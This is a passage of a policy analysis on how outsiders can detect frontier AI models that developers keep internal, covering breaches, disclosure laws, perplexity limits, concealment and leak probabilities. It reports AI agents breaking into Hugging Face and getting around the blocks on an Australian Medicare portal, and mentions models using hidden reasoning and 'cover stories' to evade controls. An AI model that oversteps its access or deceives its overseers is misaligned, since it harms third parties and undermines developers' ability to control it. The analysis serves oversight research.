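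1 − (1 − 1/500)^700 ≈ 75%.

If the agents share what they find, the group makes all three discoveries with a probability of 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%. A lone agent would make all three once in 125 million attempts. If each agent of a stronger model is five times as likely to make each discovery, the group's chance of making all three rises to almost 100%. A successful attack is only about 2.4 times as likely with the stronger model, so seeing one would raise the probability an outsider assigns to the stronger model from 20% to about 37%.

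To do better, an investigator would need to know how many agents took part, how long they worked and how many attempts failed. Hugging Face had only some of this information, since most failed attempts never reached its servers, and OpenAI had the rest.

Still, a breach is harder to fake than a developer's claims about its own model. The victim has its own logs and no obvious reason to promote the attacker's model, and admitting responsibility exposes the developer to lawsuits and investigations. The breach was also a useful early sign of what OpenAI was about to release. About six weeks after admitting responsibility, the company launched GPT-6 Astra, which it had already said might have critical cyber capabilities. Outsiders could have correctly predicted from the breach that OpenAI would release a strong hacking model, although Astra was not the model that had broken into Hugging Face.

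### Public code and bug reports

Unreleased models also leave traces when they do what their developers want. For example, Anthropic bought Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, in December 2025. In July 2026 it became public that a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 had ported Bun, adapting it to a different technical basis. Customers could already use Fable 5 by then, so the disclosure came too late to warn anyone about the model.

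Bun's code is public, so outsiders can test whether the port works. But the finished code doesn't show which model wrote it, how many attempts it needed or how much people corrected. A fast port of a large program might come from a better model or from many copies of an existing one. Porting also suits AI unusually well because programmers can check the new version against the old one, so a successful port is weaker evidence that the model could design such a program from scratch.

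Like the Riemann proof, reports of software flaws are easy to check without trusting the company behind them. Some public reports credit Claude Mythos by name, which settles whose model found the flaw. Without such a credit, outsiders might still notice that one company is suddenly reporting far more flaws. But a spike in reports, like the one around the release of Mythos Preview, can also mean people are searching harder with the same tools.

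Such reports usually appear late, because people who find a software flaw normally keep it secret until the maker has fixed it. On 6 July, OpenAI told the maker of Artifactory, the software its agents had exploited, about one flaw. By 28 July, as Willison noted, the public release notes for a new version credited OpenAI with reporting eight. An outsider who saw only those notes could not have told whether OpenAI's staff, GPT-5.6 Sol or an unreleased model had found the flaws.

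### How long breaches stay hidden

A breach of an Australian government website took much longer to become public than the attack on Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that an OpenAI research model entered a restricted statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. The model had been looking for health spending figures and got around the blocks it met.

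The Australian government didn't notice when an OpenAI agent breached its Medicare portal. OpenAI discovered the breach in August, during a review it had started partly because of the Hugging Face attack, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public two weeks later. The investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach, according to *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026).

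Anthropic and Google have disclosed breaches too. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) names Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model as the models involved in the breaches Anthropic disclosed. The disclosure dates don't show who noticed the breaches first.

| Breach | When it happened | Who noticed first | Developer's role made public | Delay |
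|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July 2026 | The victim, by 13 July | 21 July | 10 days |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June 2026 | The developer, in August | 24 September | 14 weeks |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April 2026 | Not clear | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Google's breach | May 2026 | Not clear | September | 3 to 5 months |

The delay was shortest in the case where the victim itself noticed the attack. Hugging Face is a technology company with AI-assisted monitoring, and the agents had broken into parts of the infrastructure that runs its services. The Medicare agent had reached only health statistics and some internal files, which gave the government less to notice.

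If a breach becomes public 14 weeks after it happens, it is much less useful as a sign of what a developer has now. The best public models usually gain about 4 points on the ECI in that time, so customers may be able to buy a better model before they hear about the breach.

The Medicare case was also weaker evidence of ability. Albanese said that the agent "didn't accept no for an answer", which describes its persistence more than its skill. To judge its skill, outsiders would need to know how strong the portal's blocks were and whether a public model with the same instructions would have got past them. A developer could run that comparison privately, but a victim usually has neither the unreleased model nor the original instructions.

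The true delays are probably longer than the table suggests, because it can include only breaches that somebody has found. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach in a review prompted partly by an attack that Hugging Face had caught. If Hugging Face had missed that attack, the Medicare breach might still be unknown.

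## What must developers disclose about models they keep inside?

Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have required developers to report on models they use only internally, to make oversight depend less on lucky discoveries like that of the Medicare breach. Most of these reports go to officials, and the public sees very little of them.

### What the laws require

Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act have nearly identical provisions on internal use. The main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use. They must also regularly send a state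 office summaries of any internal-use risk assessments.

The EU's AI Act is a general law, and a code of practice sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply with it. The code's detailed commitments apply only to companies that have signed it.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers reports on internal models | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | The same | Placing a model on the market, which may include building it into a system for the company's own use |
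| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office |
| How often | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The same, but the office must agree to another schedule | When the model's capabilities change materially |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Required even if the model is never released |
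| What the public sees | The framework, but not the summaries | The same | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce the risk |
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025 |

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have made developers publish their risk assessments of internal models, but legislators removed this requirement, according to a bill analysis by the California State Assembly. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. California will publish annual reports on safety incidents from 2027 and New York from 2028, but the reports will include only anonymised and combined information.

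The 10^26 threshold may miss some capable models. The lowest estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute are only just above it, and GPT-5, a better model, very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5.

The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. In the RAISE bill text published by the New York State Senate (2026), most categories require death, injury or a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or over $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face breach caused none of these. It could still have qualified under the remaining category, which covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe and happened outside a test designed to provoke it. The hidden reasoning and "cover stories" that Axios's sources described might fit that category better. Even if a developer reported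 such an incident, outsiders could not get the report through New York's public-records law.

Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, but a developer that publishes nothing about an internal model can't break this rule. New York caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. That is much less than misled shareholders could claim.

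### A model the company never sells

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in these laws. The laws often leave it unclear whether internal models are covered, occasional assessments can't keep up with models that change constantly, and regulators can't independently find out which models a company has. All three gaps matter, for example, for a model that a large Californian developer finishes training in March, uses for research until December and never sells.

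SB 53 requires a developer to review its risk assessments when it decides to use a model "extensively internally", but it doesn't define "extensively". Suppose a model finishes training at the end of March, and 30 researchers use it in the spring, which the developer considers part of testing. In July, the whole research staff starts using it, and the developer assesses the risk. The developer sends the state its next quarterly summary at the end of September. At the usual rate, the best public models would gain about 7 points on the ECI in those six months.

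The summary need not include test results, and the state has no independent way to check it. Meanwhile, the developer may have trained the model further on its own code and connected it to more internal tools. The developer decides which changes are large enough to require a new disclosure. It does not have to publish a report on a particular model until a third party gets to use it.

A cautious developer could assess the model in March and report it immediately. The law leaves that choice to the company, so outsiders can't infer from the lack of an official report that no such model exists.

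The EU rules might cover the same model if staff used it in Europe. Kwon and Casper argue that a developer who builds a model into an internal system has "put it into service", and that the law treats the model as if it were on the market. They rely on Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the AI Act. The recital excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market, although it also states that models posing systemic risk should always be covered. Kwon and Casper think that speeding up commercial AI development shouldn't count as exempt scientific research, but these boundaries are untested. If the developer's lawyers disagreed with Kwon and Casper, European regulators would mainly see a high-level description of the developer's safety procedures.

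New York also requires developers to register, which will give its regulators a list of them. The list would help regulators find an obscure company, but OpenAI and Anthropic are already well known for training frontier models. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would go further and let officials request code, training data and model weights. Officials would still need to know which company to ask, and the bill's ban on deployment without compliance would not apply to a model that never left the company.

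### Protection for whistleblowers

When officials can't inspect a model, they depend on employees to report problems. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the suspicions of California's attorney general.

SB 53 protects employees from retaliation if they report safety concerns to regulators or within the company, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates on how they are investigating a complaint.

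But these provisions cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trained a model and noticed a sudden jump in its abilities might not qualify. Legislators dropped contractors from the bill, which leaves out many of the outside experts who test models. The provisions also don't appear to cover employees who talk to journalists, as Axios's sources did. The RAISE Act has no equivalent protections.

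Officials can compare a tip with the company's quarterly summary, which journalists can't see. The summaries may therefore be most useful when someone inside the company contradicts them.

### What researchers want developers to disclose

The case for more disclosure predates these laws. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix and colleagues warned that an internal model could exploit its access to model weights and training systems, and that a few insiders could gain great power from a model nobody else knew about. They called for regular reports and outside oversight. Charnock and colleagues turned the general idea into a list of questions in April 2026:

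- Capabilities: How is the internal model related to public ones? How does it score on tests of AI research and software engineering? What share of the company's internal computing for running models does it use?
- Usage: Which tasks does it do, and does it work without human guidance for seconds, hours or days? What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review?
- Safety measures: How does the company monitor the model, and has it tried to get the model to fool the monitors?
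- Governance: Who can use it, and for what is its use forbidden?

Answers to the capability questions would help outsiders most. An answer to the first would usually settle whether a stronger model exists, which outsiders otherwise learn only through a leak or a lucky find in someone's code. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers report new test scores after every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. They concede that the best models may soon reach the maximum score on the tests they recommend.

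Developers have reasonable grounds for withholding some of this. Competitors could learn about a new training run long before release, or work out a company's research strategy from how it divides its computing power, and might speed up their own work in response. A detailed description of safeguards could also help hackers or a misaligned model get around them.

Charnock and colleagues suggest giving the public high-level summaries and giving regulators and trusted testers the details under confidentiality agreements. Sensitive facts, such as which family a model belongs to, could become public after a short delay. This would address most of the objections about trade secrets, but the public would have to trust whoever saw the details, and the delayed facts could be out of date.

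### Voluntary reports

Developers already publish some of what Charnock and colleagues ask for. Anthropic's Risk Reports discuss dangers from its models, including those it uses for its own research, and outsiders can criticise them. METR could object publicly to the survey of 16 employees in the February 2026 report because Anthropic had described it. If Anthropic had instead sent California a confidential summary, the public might not have known how thin the evidence was.

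Such reports are more convincing when outsiders can question the company or test its claims. For an earlier report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents and answered its questions. METR's David Rein later spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

OpenAI published figures on its internal use of agents in September 2026 and thinks such disclosures should eventually be mandatory, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. By mid-August, the median researcher was using over $600 worth of computing a day at customer prices. Across the research organisation, agents worked 3.1 days for every day of human work, up from less than one before June.

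OpenAI counts eight hours as a day, so one agent running around the clock works three days every 24 hours. A ratio of 3.1 therefore means only about one agent per researcher running nonstop. The figures show that OpenAI's staff rapidly came to rely on agents, but not how much useful work the agents did or whether they ran on an unreleased model.

### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

In November, OpenAI published a more direct measure of its models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. He also wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can monitor AI behaviour well enough.

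Perplexity applies to a base model, the product of pre-training. The model reads a text it has not seen before and assigns a probability to each possible next token. For a text of N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × sum of ln(probability the model gave to each correct token).

Lower scores are better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would score 0.69, and a perfect predictor would score 0. OpenAI tested its models on a fixed sample of company code that it had kept out of their training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The percentages in the table are the typical probabilities (geometric means) that the models gave the correct token, calculated from the scores on the assumption that OpenAI used natural logarithms.

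| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Model used for open mathematics problems | About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing questions |
| Possible future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50% | Unknown new abilities |

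OpenAI voluntarily published a graph that included its next internal model, giving outsiders a number for how far its pre-training had advanced beyond its public products. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* noted a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap to the unreleased model.

That number is a poor guide to the finished model's abilities. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite nearly three years of progress between them. Most of that progress came from post-training and reasoning, which perplexity doesn't capture. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reports that Pachocki listed this weakness. He also acknowledged that nobody knows the lowest achievable score, and that smaller improvements may bring larger gains in ability as models approach it.

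Comparing models from different companies is harder still, because their tokenizers split text differently. If one model splits a 1,000-byte text into 250 tokens with an average error of 0.8 per token, and another splits it into 200 tokens with an average error of 1.0, both have a total error of 200 and predict the text equally well. Dividing the total by the number of bytes instead of tokens removes the difference. Microsoft avoided the problem because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had access to OpenAI's test set. Its MAI-2 base model scored 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

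Other outsiders can't repeat these measurements because they lack the company code and the base models, and OpenAI admits that the test sample is small. An independent body could keep its own secret texts and run each developer's base model on them in a secure enclave, as testers did with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. It would also have to ensure that the developer submitted its best model. Companies usually want high scores, but if a limit applied, a company that wanted to keep training would benefit from a low one. It could submit an older checkpoint, or stop pre-training just short of the limit and put more effort into reinforcement learning.

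Pachocki did not name a first limit or give a date for it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. In Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, his example of a condition for passing a limit is having a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Outside experts would have to judge whether a new method was good enough, which is harder than checking a number.

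OpenAI's decision to publish the scores still weakens the claim that such figures are too sensitive to share. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its own scores, but thought securities law might prevent this until 14 December, when the restrictions that followed its stock-market listing end.

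## Which signals would survive if a developer hid a much stronger model?

Developers have rarely had a reason to hide their best models, but limits like the ones Pachocki proposed would give them one. OpenAI and Anthropic have publicised results from models that customers could not yet use. Most of the evidence about past signals therefore comes from companies that wanted people to hear about their next model, or at least didn't mind. A company that wanted to hide a model would leave fewer signs.

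### Three degrees of concealment

Concealment is a developer's deliberate effort to keep outsiders from learning what a model can do. It comes in three degrees:

- Silence: the developer neither releases nor announces the model. Its staff use the model freely, and outside testers may see it under a confidentiality agreement.
- Secrecy: only a few employees know about the model, and no outside testers do.
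- Deception: the developer makes false statements about its models, or shows testers a weaker model and presents it as its best.

OpenAI stayed silent about the research prototype that helped break into Hugging Face. It was running many copies, but the public heard of the model only because of the attack. There is no well-documented case of a frontier developer actively misleading outsiders to hide a stronger model, which could mean that none has tried or that one succeeded. Such deception would take little technical effort. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick in the arena that was more popular with voters than the one it released. A developer hiding its progress would enter a weaker version instead.

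The table gives a rough judgement of what each signal would still show.

| Signal | Who controls it | Cost of suppressing it | Under silence | Under secrecy | Under deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks | Employees | Slower work, because fewer people can help | That a model exists, and sometimes its purpose | The same, but less often | That the company lied, if the leak is detailed |
| Names in code | Developer | Almost none | Nothing, if no launch is planned | Nothing | The name of a weaker model |
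| Stealth models | Developer | Lost feedback from users | Nothing | Nothing | How good a weaker model is |
| Leaker accounts, staff hints and hiring | Employees and developer | Strict rules and slower hiring | That something may be coming | Very little | Possibly a false trail |
| Executives' claims | Developer | Lost publicity | Nothing | Nothing | A falsehood that investors might sue over |
| Chips, data centres and power | Developer, builders, suppliers and utilities | Enormous | How much computing power the developer could use | The same | The same |
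| Pre-release evaluations | Developer | Less trust from customers and officials | Results that testers may not be free to publish | Nothing | Accurate results for a weaker model |
| Held-out benchmarks | Developer | Lost publicity | Nothing | Nothing | An accurate score for a weaker model |
| Outside effects | Developer in part, and victims | A less useful model, cut off from the internet | That some model did something | The same | The same, but the developer may blame a public model |
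| Legal disclosures | Lawmakers and developer | Fines and lawsuits | Summaries that only officials see | Little, if few staff use the model | A false report that an employee could expose |

### Why data centres would not give the model away

The signals that come from developers themselves would disappear first. Names in code and stealth models are by-products of preparing a launch, so a developer that never plans to sell a model won't produce them. It can also stop boasting and submitting models to testers, though it would lose some publicity and trust.

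Data centres would remain visible, but they look much the same whether the model inside is ordinary or far ahead. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer opens a record-sized site 90% of the time when it has a model a generation ahead, and 85% of the time when it doesn't. Seeing the site should raise an outsider's estimate that the developer has such a model from 20% to only 21%. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's admission that even after a perfect analysis, "we may still be in the dark about who uses it".

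Outsiders would learn least from a developer's data centers if the hidden model's improvement came from better algorithms. If it came from a huge training run, they could at least have seen that the developer had enough chips, although compute estimates are imprecise.

The cases from 2026 fit this result. Outsiders learned of OpenAI's prototype through a break-in, and of Anthropic's Models 2, 3 and 4 through METR, which Anthropic had invited in. No satellite image or electricity bill pointed to any of them. But these cases would not include a model that a developer had successfully hidden.

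Heavy internal use of a hidden model should leave less computing power for customers, who might notice slower service or tighter limits. But a surge in demand has the same effect, and outsiders couldn't tell the two apart when Anthropic rented extra capacity in the third quarter of 2026.

The developer's other products are a better signal, because a company with a much stronger model will probably use it to train small models that are unusually good for their size. Outsiders could measure this, although a better training method might produce the same result without a hidden model.

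### What governments could find

Governments can use tools the public lacks. Most research on these tools concerns international agreements to limit AI, which a country might violate by secretly building a data centre. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) concludes that states can use their own intelligence gathering to detect large sites and unusual patterns in energy use, chip imports and payments. It considers such methods weak against violations in software and determined concealment.

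*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how small a site can be before it becomes hard to find. If nobody tries to hide it, a site with 10,000 H100 equivalents, which draws about 10 megawatts (MW), is mostly detectable because it needs large cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. A site with 1,000 could use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket. In a test the paper cites, a program searching satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 MW and missed all four below it.

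Deliberate hiding makes the estimates much less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents, though they think hiding a site at the upper end would be difficult. They also tried to use sales figures to limit how many chips could be hidden. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten guess that much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. They caution that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

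Even the smallest of these sites could reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in the Californian and New York laws. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would take about 290 days, and 100,000 would take about a month.

A hidden site's power supply could also reveal it, but a state could generate its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s consume about 130 MW and notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate that much. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) found in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that a working underwater site would be hard to detect, but that its construction and maintenance would be much easier to spot. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and fewer can lay the power cables such a site would need. Maintenance would be frequent,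 since Meta's Llama 3 training run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. They consider underground sites and ordinary-looking industrial buildings more likely hiding places.

An established AI company can train a secret model in a publicly known data centre, so officials would have to find out what the chips were doing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a power meter outside the operator's control could detect a large training run from the regular rise and fall in power use.

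When operators did not try to hide their training runs, the researchers' method caught at least 96% of them from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, a site with no large training run would set off about three false alarms a day, since a day has 288 five-minute periods. For operators that did try to hide, the researchers used a full day of data and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and still caught at least 87% of runs that used the best hiding strategy they found.

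These figures come from simulated power data, so the error rates at a real data centre could be worse. Other equipment whose power use has a similar rhythm can also trigger the alarm. Detecting a training run at a company like OpenAI would tell outsiders little they didn't already know, and the meter couldn't show whether the resulting model was any good.

Inspectors could learn more from people and records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking what companies claim to use their chips for. An AI company that said it had spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations, for example, would look suspicious. The paper also proposes using suppliers' records, and checking building designs for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. Nobody has measured how often these methods would fail.

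Inspectors who found the right model would still have to measure its capabilities. According to a theoretical result in *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), no test based only on behaviour can distinguish a strong model from a weaker one that it imitates exactly. Inspectors would therefore also need evidence from inside the company, such as training records and staff interviews.

### How long could employees keep the secret?

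The developer can't fully control its employees, and each additional person who knows about the model might talk. If people leak independently of each other,

chance of no leak = e^(−pNt),

where N is the number of people who know, p is the yearly leak rate per person, and t is the time in years. At p = 1%, 500 people would stay silent for a year with a probability of 0.7%, and 20 people with a probability of 82%. Secrecy therefore seems feasible for a small team but almost hopeless for a whole research department.

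This reasoning is close to a model that Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used to argue that large conspiracies quickly fall apart. His published formula is slightly different:

chance of no leak = e^(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N]).

For 20 people, Grimes's formula gives the secret an 83% chance of lasting a year, almost the same as the simpler version. For 500 people it gives 37%, because the part in square brackets can never exceed 1. It would give the same 37% even if every member were certain to talk within the year. The simpler version is more sensible for large groups, since for 500 people it gives 0.7%, the same as multiplying 500 separate 99% chances of silence.

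The choice of p matters more than the formula. Grimes estimated it from three secrets that came out: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study, which left Black men with syphilis untreated, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. His estimates range from about 4 to 245 in a million, so 1% is about 40 times his highest figure. The table uses the simpler formula to give the chance that nobody leaks for a year.

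| People who know | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.0245% (Grimes's highest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 98% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 98% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% | 88% |

If Grimes's highest estimate applied to AI companies, 500 employees would probably keep the secret for a year. But he deliberately assumed very large numbers of people, which lowers the estimated chance that any one of them leaks. For PRISM, he counted all 30,000 NSA employees. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that an institution's size is a poor guide to how many of its members could have exposed the secret. For the FBI case, Grimes counted 500 forensic staff, although only 28 of them worked on the hair analysis at the centre of the scandal. With 28 people, his method gives a leak rate of about 0.4% per person per year.

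Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, calls the numbers of people involved guesswork and points out that three cases are too few to estimate a leak rate. All three secrets also came out, and including secrets that were kept would lower the estimate by an unknown amount.

Leaks from AI companies offer a rough check on Grimes's estimates. The November 2026 Axios report relied on more than two dozen sources at or close to OpenAI and Anthropic. If 5,000 people knew about the internal debates (an invented figure), about 0.5% of them spoke to this one outlet. That suggests a rate closer to 1% than to Grimes's estimates. But the sources were describing a dispute that many colleagues already knew about, and a small team sworn to secrecy might be more careful.

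The formula also assumes that people decide independently. But one alarming test result could lead several employees to talk in the same week, while loyalty, fear of prosecution, or owning shares that would lose value after a leak could keep a whole team quiet. The yearly rate may therefore vary widely between companies, and outsiders don't know whether it is high or low at the company they are watching.

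This uncertainty limits what outsiders can infer from the absence of leaks. Suppose an outsider thinks that annual leak rates of 1% and 0.0245% per person are equally likely. If 500 people knew about a hidden model, the chance of a year without a leak would be about 45%, the average of 0.7% and 88%. An outsider who initially put the chance of a hidden model at 20% should lower it to about 10% after such a year. If only 20 people knew, the estimate should drop to about 18%.

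A leak may also fail to convince anyone. Hagen notes that confessions and rumours often don't settle whether a conspiracy happened. The Tuskegee researchers published their work in medical journals, yet the study continued for decades. An anonymous report that a company has a "far more powerful" model is also easy to dismiss. If only one leak in four contained a detail that outsiders could check, the rate of useful leaks would drop from 1% to 0.25%, and a group of 500 people would have a 29% chance of going a year without a useful leak.

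### What changes when AI does the work?

A developer that uses AI agents for research may need to tell fewer people the secret. If the best internal model made Anthropic's staff 12 times as productive, as they guessed in METR's informal polls, about 42 people could do the work of 500. If each person had a 1% chance of leaking the secret in a year, the chance of keeping it for that year would be 66% with 42 people, compared with 0.7% with 500.

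Using agents in place of people helps keep a model secret mainly when the project starts small. If 500 people already know about a model, they will still know about it after agents replace most of them, and those who lose their jobs may have less reason to stay quiet. Grimes's original paper made a related mistake in its graphs, which showed the chance of exposure falling as conspirators died, as if an exposed secret could become secret again. Robbins and other readers pointed this out, and *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) changed the formula so that the risk from each period adds to the risk from earlier ones. Grimes's main conclusions didn't change, because they assumed a constant number of people.

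Agents can also expose a secret by accident, as OpenAI's did when they attacked Hugging Face. A developer could reduce this risk by cutting its agents off from the internet, but that would make them less useful for research, which often requires outside software and data. Replacing employees with agents therefore lowers the risk of leaks but raises the risk of break-ins and other visible mistakes.

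### Twelve months with a hidden model

In this invented scenario, a developer holds the public record on the ECI. On 1 January, it finishes training a model that scores 17 points higher, which puts it about a generation ahead. The training run was of ordinary size, and the improvement came from better methods. The developer tells only a few people at first, but needs more of its staff to use the model as the year goes on. The last two columns use the simpler leak formula.

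| Quarter | Inside the company | What outsiders see | No leak so far, p = 1% | No leak so far, p = 0.0245% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 30 people know | A routine product update and a new building at a known site | 93% | 99.8% |
| April to June | 200 people know | Tighter usage limits and fewer research job advertisements | 56% | 99% |
| July to September | 500 people know, and the hidden model writes training data for a small one | A small model that scores 5 points above the trend line | 16% | 96% |
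| October to December | The same 500 people know, and agents do most of the research | Many reports of software flaws, and news of a break-in that happened in summer | 5% | 93% |

In the first quarter, outsiders have no reason to suspect anything. The new building is one of many, and the product update fits the trend. California may receive a summary of the developer's risk assessments at the end of March, but the public won't see it.

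The signs in the second quarter are real but ambiguous. The developer has tightened usage limits because its researchers need the chips, but customers will probably assume the service has become popular. Fewer job advertisements could mean agents are doing the work, or that the company is saving money. The leak risk has grown much faster than the visible evidence. At p = 1%, the chance that the secret has lasted until the end of June is only a little better than even.

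The small model gives outsiders their first useful measurement in the third quarter. If they think a score 5 points above the trend is twice as likely from a developer with a hidden model as from one without, that score should raise their estimate of the chance that a hidden model exists from 20% to 33%. They shouldn't raise it much further, because Claude Fable 5.2 was about 6 points above the trend and that wasn't evidence of a secret predecessor. If the developer decided to deceive testers, it could present the small model as its best. The testers would then publish a score that was accurate for that model but misleading about the company's capabilities.

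By the fourth quarter, several signs fit a hidden model, and an employee has probably talked if the leak rate is anywhere near 1%. The break-in is the best public sign, but because detection takes time, it shows what the developer had months earlier. An outsider would still need a test result from inside the company to know the developer's current lead.

If the public record rose at its usual rate over the year, it gained about 14 points, and the hidden January model is now only about 3 points ahead. But the developer also had that year to use the model for research. If its internal progress was 1.9 times the usual rate, the factor METR estimated for Anthropic, its newest model would be 27 points above the January model and about 30 points ahead of the public record. In that case, a leak about the January model would make the developer's lead look much smaller than it was.

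### Would a developer keep its best model off the market?

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Of the 20 who clearly addressed whether companies would release models capable of AI research, half expected companies to keep them internal, 20% expected a public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or on government action.

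The sample was small and not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found some of the participants through personal contacts. "Internal" meant only that the public couldn't use a model, so participants were predicting something closer to silence than to deception. They named several pressures against secrecy, including the need for revenue, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting about capabilities.

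A start-up founder among them argued that commercial pressure would prevent long concealment. AI companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year", he said, and they have to show investors growing revenue. Holding back a model is expensive, especially if a competitor releases one that is just as good. The sums have grown since then, as Anthropic's computing commitments show. Frontier models also improve so quickly that an unsold one soon loses much of its commercial value.

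In practice, the desire to boast has been at least as strong a pressure to disclose, as with OpenAI's Mathematical Olympiad result and Anthropic's Riemann proof. Such results attract researchers and investors even when no product is ready. A company that hid its best model would lose this benefit and risk a competitor taking the credit first.

Other participants explained why a company might hold back its best model anyway. A former researcher at a frontier company argued that a company may gain more from using its computing power internally than from selling access to it, since $100,000 of computing power might do AI research that would cost $1 million in salaries. A PhD student expected companies to keep their largest models and sell cheaper ones trained on their output, a process called distillation. This would bring in revenue without letting competitors copy the original.

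The reply is persuasive because a company can sell some models and withhold others. Anthropic already spends most of its computing budget on training, research and internal work. It could keep its best model internal and still grow, as long as its second-best models were competitive. Investors might not object, or even notice, if revenue kept rising.

Commercial pressure is therefore a better argument against a company hiding all its progress than against it hiding its best model. The pressure is also weakest over short periods, when a company can rely on revenue from its existing products. Hagen, drawing on the philosopher David Coady, points out that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy to succeed. In the twelve-month scenario with a 1% leak rate, the first leak is most likely to come in the third quarter, after the hidden model has been used to develop its successor for at least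 six months.
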